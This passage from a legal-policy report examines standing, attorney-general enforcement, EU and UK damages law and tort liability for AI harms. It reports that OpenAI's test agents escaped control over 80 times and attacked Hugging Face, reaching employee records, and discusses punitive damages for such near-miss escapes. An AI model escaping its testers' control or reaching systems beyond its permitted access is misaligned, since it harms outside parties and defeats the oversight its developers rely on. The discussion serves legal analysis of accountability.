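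The same court was stricter in *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025), where a shopper's receipt showed too many digits of her card number. The biometric law lets any "aggrieved" person sue, but the court found no similar grant in the federal law about receipts. It therefore applied Illinois's ordinary standing rule, which requires an injury, and held that an increased risk of identity theft wasn't enough.

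A California appeals court took a similar view in *Limon v. Circle K* (2022). A job applicant said that a background-check form broke the federal credit reporting law, but the form hadn't harmed him. He lost in federal court for lack of standing, then lost in state court too.

California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and in 2004 voters limited private suits to people who had lost "money or property." Even a small loss counts. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers could sue because they had bought locks wrongly labeled "Made in U.S.A." that they wouldn't have bought otherwise.

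A user who lost $3 in the finance service example would meet this requirement. In the rare-loss version, a user whose money is still safe would meet it only if he had paid for the service and wouldn't have paid had he known about the flaw. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or get their own money back under this law, but they can't collect damages or penalties.

### Why an attorney general doesn't need an injured plaintiff

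A state attorney general sues on behalf of the state, which has its own interest in making companies obey its laws. In its complaint against OpenAI, for example, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites its authority to enforce the state's consumer protection law "in the public interest." In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court reasoned that private plaintiffs aren't accountable to the public, so it is the government's job to make companies follow the law in general.

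An attorney general can also avoid most of the other obstacles that private plaintiffs face. Rule 23 doesn't apply, because a state's suit isn't a class action. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court held that companies can't use the Class Action Fairness Act to move such a suit to federal court, even if the state seeks money for thousands of residents. Arbitration clauses generally don't bind the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Court let a federal agency seek money for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate his own disputes.

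These advantages matter in both versions of the finance service. In the three-dollar version, an attorney general could seek refunds for every user without certifying a class. In the rare-loss version, she could seek an order to fix the flaw before the first theft, without showing that any particular user faced a substantial risk.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar role nationally. Its 1980 policy statement on unfair practices covers both diffuse and probabilistic harm, because it treats an injury as substantial if it does a small harm to many people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. But in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the commission's main method of getting money back for consumers, so the FTC now relies more on orders about future conduct.

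### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on November 16, 2026. The suit concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's escaped test agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Bonta relies on two legal theories. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but left safeguards out of experimental models and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

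The second theory is public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens every computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against it. Under *Clapper*, a private plaintiff in federal court would have trouble using the cost of that protection to establish standing, but the state doesn't have to show that it spent anything.

California's nuisance claim is more conventional than Florida's. Florida wants a court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to State AG Report. Not all judges accept that theory. California objects to what OpenAI does with its own computers, which is closer to a conventional nuisance such as a landfill leaking onto neighbors' land.

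California is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of any money or property OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size:

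80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000

But if the judge counted every Californian who read a misleading promise, the maximum penalty for a million readers would be $5 billion. California judges have counted misleading statements this way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta's misrepresentation theory could therefore lead to far larger penalties than one based on the hacks alone. The judge would also have to consider how serious the violations were and how much OpenAI can afford.

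### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

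The first point has some support. The evaluation group METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on instructions in prompts, to control the models they test, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But a company usually can't defend itself by pointing out that its competitors take the same risk. An attorney general has to sue some company first, and it is reasonable to choose one whose agents have just attacked someone.

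The new safeguards could matter more in court, because California judges usually refuse an injunction against conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to resume. Bonta will probably answer that OpenAI lost control dozens of times and that, according to his complaint, it still hasn't explained all of those incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

That dispute also shows how far an attorney general's power to investigate goes. Unlike a private plaintiff, Bonta could demand OpenAI's documents before he sued, and he issued a subpoena in September. He says OpenAI sent back little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. A company that resists a subpoena can force the state to go to court to enforce it, but the state doesn't have to prove its case first.

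Some private individuals may have their own claims. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses in some incidents. Those employees could argue, like other data-breach plaintiffs, that the disclosure itself injured them. A judge would then have to decide whether information read only by an AI agent has reached an outsider. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit law group has also sued over the July attack in state court.

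### Who enforces the new frontier AI laws?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

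These duties apply before anyone gets hurt, so SB 53 suits unrealized harm much better than negligence law does. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1,500 times that amount, $1.5 billion, over pirated books. Individuals can't sue for a breach of the safety rules. The main exception is for certain employees whose employer punishes them for reporting a danger.

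In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). Even if the accusation was correct, the group couldn't collect penalties itself. It could only try to persuade the attorney general to act.

Private plaintiffs may be able to enforce SB 53 indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices. Californians have sometimes used it to enforce other statutes that gave them no right to sue. A customer who lost money because a developer broke its own safety plan might try the same. The claim would be uncertain because a judge could decide that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

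The cover page of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but that is harder to prove than a misleading statement to customers.

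New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Who can seek penalties | Maximum per violation | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
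| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 | Yes, if they lost money or property |
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | $1 million | Not over the safety rules |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

The oldest law in the table has the smallest maximum penalty per violation, but it could produce the largest total penalty because a company can violate it millions of times. A developer is likely to violate SB 53 only a few times, for example by failing to publish a plan or report an incident.

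### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't repeal a state law by order. Six months later states were passing more of them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado, however, had already repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination when the administration put forward a proposal aimed partly at that law in July 2026, as Sequeira reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

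At least two draft bills in Congress would go further. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on some state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models," and in exchange large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft that became public in September would also override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

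The House wording would probably block enforcement of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, since both target developers of advanced models. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every business, so they don't obviously target AI. OpenAI could still argue that using them to control how it tests models has the same effect as a law aimed at AI. A ban like this could therefore remove the laws that set out developers' duties in advance and leave states with older, vaguer ones.

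In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Fear as an injury in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for "non-material" damage, meaning harm other than physical or financial loss. Claimants face no equivalent of Article III's standing requirement, so the dispute is over what counts as damage.

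Austria's postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings for advertisers. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, and he sued for €1,000, although the postal service had not shared this with anyone. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), decided in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of data protection rules isn't enough by itself to justify compensation, much as the US Supreme Court had said in *Spokeo* about the right to sue. But it also held that the damage doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness, so real but minor distress can qualify.

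Seven months later, the court ruled on a claim based on fear in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21). Hackers had stolen data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and put it online. A woman claimed about €510 because she feared that someone would use her data to blackmail or attack her. The court held that fear of misuse can be damage even if no misuse has happened, as long as the fear is well founded. It also required the agency to prove that its security had been adequate.

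This is considerably easier than suing in the US, where distress generally counts only if the risk is already substantial. The woman could also sue immediately, unlike the hospital patient in Puerto Rico, who waited for a fraud and then couldn't trace it to the breach.

However, the EU's Court of Justice said in a 2024 German case that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse doesn't justify compensation if nobody else has read the data. An electronics store had given a customer's purchase and credit documents to the wrong person, and an employee got them back within half an hour. Patients whose records are in a model's training data but have never appeared in its output may be in much the same position. They would have a better claim if researchers had shown that the model can reproduce such records.

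### What is loss of control worth?

In 2021 someone published data on about 533 million Facebook users. They had collected it by entering huge lists of phone numbers into a feature that helps people find their friends. Thousands of Germans sued. Many couldn't show fraud or even much anxiety, and lower courts disagreed about whether to award them damages.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice chose one of these cases to settle the question, and ruled on November 18, 2024, that losing control of personal data is damage in itself. The user didn't have to show that anyone had misused his data, or that he was afraid. The judges suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

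The ruling comes close to setting a fixed price for a privacy violation. Paying €100 to each of the roughly six million Germans affected would have cost about €600 million. But nobody receives the money automatically, and €100 is hardly worth a lawsuit. German consumer groups can now sue for many people at once, but each person has to register. The total therefore depends on how many people take the trouble to do so, which is the usual problem with diffuse harm.

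European consumer groups can also act before any harm occurs. In May 2025, one asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its German users' public posts, days before Meta planned to start. The group didn't have to find a user who had suffered a loss, but the court refused its request because the judges thought the training was probably lawful. An American court might never have considered whether the training was lawful, since it hadn't begun and nobody could identify a private message that Meta had read.

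### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless.

The directive also deals with the evidence problem. If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are "likely." The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

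The presumption could help the patient whose tumor an AI tool missed, but much depends on how national courts interpret "likely". If it means more than 50 percent, a patient with a 29 percent probability of causation still loses, and the presumption adds little to the ordinary rule. A lower threshold would make the presumption more useful.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, leaks of private information or discrimination. Users of the finance service would get no compensation under it in either version.

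A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. It would have made careless AI companies easier to sue under national law, including for discrimination, by letting judges presume that the carelessness caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of those harms now rely on ordinary national rules, which differ among the 27 member states.

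### Lloyd v Google

Britain's highest court, unlike Germany's, refused to allow compensation for loss of control over personal data alone. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google over the same Safari tracking that led to the failed class action in Delaware. He represented more than four million iPhone users in England and Wales and claimed the same amount for each of them for loss of control over their data, to avoid examining each person's experience. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

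In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Lloyd. Under the law at the time, people could claim for financial loss or distress, but not for loss of control over their data alone. Damages also had to reflect what Google had done with each person's data. Some users had browsed a lot and others hardly at all, and the least affected member of the class might have lost nothing.

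Lloyd's claim failed because he had designed it to need no individual evidence. A similar problem ended a suit on behalf of about 1.6 million hospital patients whose records a London hospital group had shared with Google's AI company DeepMind. In 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the patients' situations differed too much, since some had publicly disclosed their own treatment.

*Lloyd* concerned an older statute, and British judges have become more generous to people who sue individually. In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered claims by more than 400 police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. It held that claims need not meet a minimum level of seriousness and that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. A claimant in Britain can therefore recover for the kind of fear the EU court recognized, but millions of people with small claims still have no easy way to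 combine them.

### How much can public enforcers do?

Public enforcers don't need a class or an injured plaintiff, but they have to choose their cases. Bonta's complaint lists eight lawyers besides him, and his office also handles many matters unrelated to AI. States can share the work. Fifteen have jointly demanded information from OpenAI about the July attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In December 2025, 42 attorneys general warned AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*). Letters cost much less than lawsuits, but companies don't have to obey them.

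Most attorneys general are elected, so they have good reason to pursue harms that voters have heard of, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But an AI service that overcharges ten million users by $3 each might never attract a complaint, even though the total loss is $30 million.

Enforcement priorities can also change with the government. In 2024 the FTC issued an order restricting Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC canceled the order, calling it an unjustified burden on AI. A private plaintiff with a valid claim doesn't need the government's permission to sue, which is a good reason to keep private suits available even where public enforcement is strong.

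Penalties are sometimes small compared with the harm or with what the company can afford. Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €265 million over the Facebook data behind the German ruling. That is about 50 cents for each of the 533 million users, while the German judges thought one user might deserve €100. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue on companies that make general-purpose models. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

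Victims may receive none of the money from civil penalties. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2026), but civil penalties go to the state, and people who used ChatGPT can't file a claim for them, as OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains. Who receives the penalties hardly matters for deterrence, but it matters a great deal to someone who lost $300,000.

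A legislature could get around the shortage of public lawyers by paying private people to sue for the state. Under a Civil War-era law, anyone who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that such a person has standing even without an injury of her own, because the government has assigned her part of its claim. California similarly lets workers sue for labor-law penalties and share 35 percent of them with their colleagues. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a provision, so an outsider who discovers a violation can report it but can't collect anything by suing.

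## Does the threat of damages still make AI developers more careful?

The threat of damages makes a company more careful when a precaution costs less than the damages it would avoid. AI developers therefore have a strong financial reason not to copy registered books from pirate websites, and a much weaker one not to overcharge millions of users by $3 each. The threat is also weak for a catastrophe whose damages the developer could never pay.

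### When does a precaution pay for itself?

A developer that cares only about money will take a precaution if:

cost of precaution < cut in accident probability × loss × share of the loss that courts charge to it

Suppose a $5 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if courts make developers pay for only a tenth of the losses they cause, the safeguard saves the developer just $1 million in expected damages, and the developer won't buy it.

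Higher damages can restore the incentive. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that if a company has to pay for harm only with probability q, courts should set damages at 1/q times the harm. Here q is one tenth, so the developer would owe ten times the harm whenever it lost in court, and the safeguard would again save it $10 million.

The right multiplier is different for each kind of harm. If copyright owners successfully sue over half of all illegal copying, and customers successfully sue over one in 100 overcharges, the correct multipliers are 2 and 100. If courts used 10 for both, a developer would treat each dollar of harm from copying as if it cost $5 and each dollar of harm from overcharging as if it cost 10 cents.

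The Constitution also limits large multipliers. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. Multiplying total damages by ten stays just below that level, because the punitive part is nine times the compensation, but a multiplier of 100 would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

### Should a careful developer have to pay?

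Most injury claims against AI developers rely on negligence, so the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that tort law applies to software unless a statute says otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability the country's default way of governing frontier AI.

RAND's 2024 report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* considers both harm that a model does itself and harm that people do with it. It warns that developers who fall short of the industry's best safety practices may face more liability. This gives a cautious company some influence over its rivals, because a jury can ask why they didn't take the same precautions. The report also warns that courts could disagree about when a developer has to pay for a criminal's misuse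 of its model.

The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law reserves it mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In Shavell's basic model, both rules lead companies to take the right precautions, but only strict liability also makes them consider whether to do the dangerous activity at all. A jury in a negligence case can consider whether a developer should have tested a model for another month, but it will rarely consider whether the developer should have built a less capable one.

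Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favors strict liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, he names the need to prove negligence as one of two main gaps in current law. This gap matters most when nobody knows how to make a system safe, because a plaintiff can't point to a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. The developer then pays no damages for releasing the system anyway.

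In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, largely because developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model produces $100 million of benefits a year, of which the developer keeps $20 million as profit, and does $30 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million a year and withdraw a model that does $70 million more good than harm. Under negligence, it would keep selling the model. But if the benefits were only $25 million, negligence would let it keep selling a model that does more harm than good.

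Neither rule is best for every use of AI. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms and lighter rules for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars. That seems sensible, because the case for strict liability is strongest when a company can cause enormous harm to people who never used its product.

Ramakrishnan would also make it easier to bring negligence claims against AI developers. If a model behaved much like a human criminal, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could expect, the plaintiff's case could reach a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. He would also let people recover for some financial and emotional injuries when the model's behavior resembles serious human wrongdoing. This could help users of the finance service if the service had knowingly lied to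 them about prices to earn a commission.

### Which victims reach court?

The best-known injury suits against AI companies concern deaths. Megan Garcia lost her son, Sewell Setzer III, to suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to artificial characters. That October, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had recently rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

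In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She allowed Garcia to claim that the app was a product with a defective design, and was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the companies agreed in principle to settle it and similar suits from other families without admitting liability, Fortune reported. The judge then dismissed Garcia's case, and the settlement terms are confidential, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

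Confidential terms make the settlement a weaker deterrent. Other developers know that Character.AI and Google settled, but not whether such a death costs a company $1 million or $50 million, so they can't tell how much a precaution would save them.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he died by suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* explains that the cases came from several California counties and are now together in San Francisco. Each family keeps its own case, unlike in a class action, but the families can share the work of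 getting evidence from OpenAI.

In August 2026 the San Francisco judge appointed four lead lawyers for the families and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

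These families may have trouble proving that a chatbot caused a suicide, since suicide usually has several causes. But unlike in the case of the users who each lost $3, the victim is known, saved conversations may show what the chatbot wrote, and a single verdict could be large enough to pay a lawyer for years of work.

If only some harms lead to lawsuits, a developer that wants to minimize its costs will spend its safety budget on those. Suppose it has $1 million to spend and two choices:

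| Project | Harm prevented | Share courts charge | Damages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a harm with identifiable victims | $10 million | 50% | $5 million |
| Prevent small losses to millions of users | $40 million | 5% | $2 million |

The developer will choose the first project, although the second would prevent four times as much harm.

The Raines' complaint alleged that OpenAI used technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the threat of damages may explain the choice, because publishers had already sued OpenAI for potentially billions of dollars, while few families had sued any chatbot maker. OpenAI could also have made that choice because a quotation is easier to detect than a suicidal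 user, or because cutting off someone in distress could itself do harm.

### When the company can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. Damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it any further, because it can't lose more than everything it has.

A developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the most the developer can expect to pay is $10 million a year (1/1,000 × $10 billion). A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to society and $5 million to the developer. Multiplying the damages by ten wouldn't change this, because the developer would already lose everything.

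The problem also arises with much smaller harms. The AI voice start-up Lovo filed for bankruptcy in 2026 while voice actors were suing it for training on their voices without proper permission, and the filing put the case on hold. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). That would cover the maximum statutory damages for willful infringement of only one copyrighted work. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same danger in AI legal services, since many of the companies that sell them are young and have little money.

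Investors valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion in 2023, when it had no revenue. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million offer from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney's offer was for a non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property, so other assets might raise additional money. Without that money, creditors would get less than 40 cents on the dollar.

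The company planned to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, and the court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 3 and 4, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale generally gets the technology without the old company's liabilities, and people with claims have to share what the buyer paid.

Lawsuits were probably only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive on "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds." Anyone injured by its chatbots who has not yet settled now has a defendant with much less money.

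When a company can't pay damages, one remedy is to hold liable a richer company that has some control over it. Shavell lists this approach, called vicarious liability, among the responses to the problem. Plaintiffs look for such a company, as Garcia did when she sued Google as well as Character.AI.

The threat of damages can also discourage useful work. In 1990 Vitek, which made jaw implants that had failed in many patients, went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the material, and it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. Cloud providers might similarly refuse to serve small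 AI companies if courts made the providers pay for those companies' mistakes.

### Liability or regulation?

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four conditions for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. The published version appeared in 1984. He wasn't writing about AI, but his conditions apply to it quite well:

| Question | When the answer favors liability | The answer for AI |
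|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company knows more than the government | Developers know their own models best |
| Can the company pay for the harm? | Yes | Large developers can pay for most accidents, but nobody can pay for the worst |
| Will victims sue? | Usually | Often after a death, rarely over a few dollars |
| Which costs less to run? | Lawsuits, if accidents are rare | Unclear |

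It is unclear whether regulation or liability costs more to administer. A regulator has to check every company, while courts act only after something goes wrong, but lawsuits are expensive once they begin. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

The conditions favor liability for harms such as a faulty diagnosis or a chatbot's defamatory answer, where the victim can usually be found and the company can pay. They favor regulation for harms that are very large or very thinly spread. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concluded that using both is generally best. Regulators lack information and set imperfect rules, so liability can encourage precautions that the rules omit.

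Legal scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first in governing AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave tort law an important but secondary role, mostly filling gaps until the government sets meaningful rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A court doesn't have to know which precautions work, as a regulator does, because it only has to make developers pay for the harm and let them find the cheapest way to reduce what they owe.

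Weil's argument is strong when developers expect to have to pay damages. For the harms that are hardest to take to court, his argument requires the law to change first, and a legislature willing to change it might also be willing to regulate.

Another problem, which Ramakrishnan raises in his 2026 article, is that a developer investigating a danger may create documents that a plaintiff will later use against it. The public depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, so he calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse." He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers look for risks and reduce them. If the law requires a test, a company can't skip it to avoid creating evidence.

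In the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists thought the most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They put mandatory audits and standards among the least promising, and became more doubtful about the feasibility of most measures as the rounds went on.

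The survey took place in January and February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts might be less pessimistic about state rules now. They also rated how feasible each measure was, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean the measure would fail if a legislature adopted it.

### Have lawsuits made anyone more careful?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence because researchers can compare doctors who face different legal risks. American soldiers treated in military hospitals long could not sue over bad care, but family members treated there could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In that setting, the threat of lawsuits seems to have led doctors to provide extra care that did little good.

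Other researchers have found that the threat of damages can make hospitals safer. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that limited malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable complications in hospitals became more common afterward. But in a 2020 review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most showed no link between legal risk and the quality of care.

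Doctors are an imperfect guide to how AI companies respond to the threat of damages. Nearly all doctors carry malpractice insurance, and their premiums often depend more on their specialty than on their own record, so a careless surgeon may pay little more than a careful one. A developer that pays its own damages has more to gain from being careful.

The clearest evidence from AI concerns training data. Internal messages in the authors' case against Anthropic showed that the company became less enthusiastic about pirated books "for legal reasons." It then spent millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books, starting before the authors sued. Deterrence is supposed to work this way, but Anthropic also kept the pirated files that later led to its $1.5 billion settlement.

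Settlements have changed what some companies train on. In late 2025 the AI music service Udio settled with Universal Music, and its rival Suno settled with Warner Music. Udio and Suno agreed to launch services based on licensed music, and Suno said it would retire its existing models. Conditions were very favorable for liability to have this effect, because the record companies owned valuable, registered recordings and could afford to sue.

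Anthropic's settlement probably encouraged other developers to acquire books lawfully, but not to stop training on them. The payment was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's value at the time, which investors put at $183 billion. The judge had also ruled that buying, scanning and training on books was legal.

Chatbot companies also changed their products after families sued. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar teenagers from open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls a month later.

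It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threat of damages, because regulators were also investigating chatbot companies and the deaths had attracted a lot of bad publicity. The changes show that companies respond to lawsuits, but they came after the deaths, and a deterrent that worked well would have led Character.AI to act before Garcia's son died.

### Extra damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that would leave nobody able to pay or collect damages. To make developers pay for that risk, his best-known proposal would add punitive damages to smaller cases where the same kind of failure could have been catastrophic.

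Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage to a company's servers. Experts testify that an escape of this kind had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

- damages for the actual harm: $10 million
- punitive damages for the risk: 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million

The developer would pay $110 million and would have a reason to prevent the next escape, while it still has the money to pay.

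Awarding punitive damages to the company with the damaged servers avoids the standing problem, because that company has an obvious injury. But the punitive award is ten times the compensation, just above the usual constitutional limit. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the award would be 100 times the compensation.

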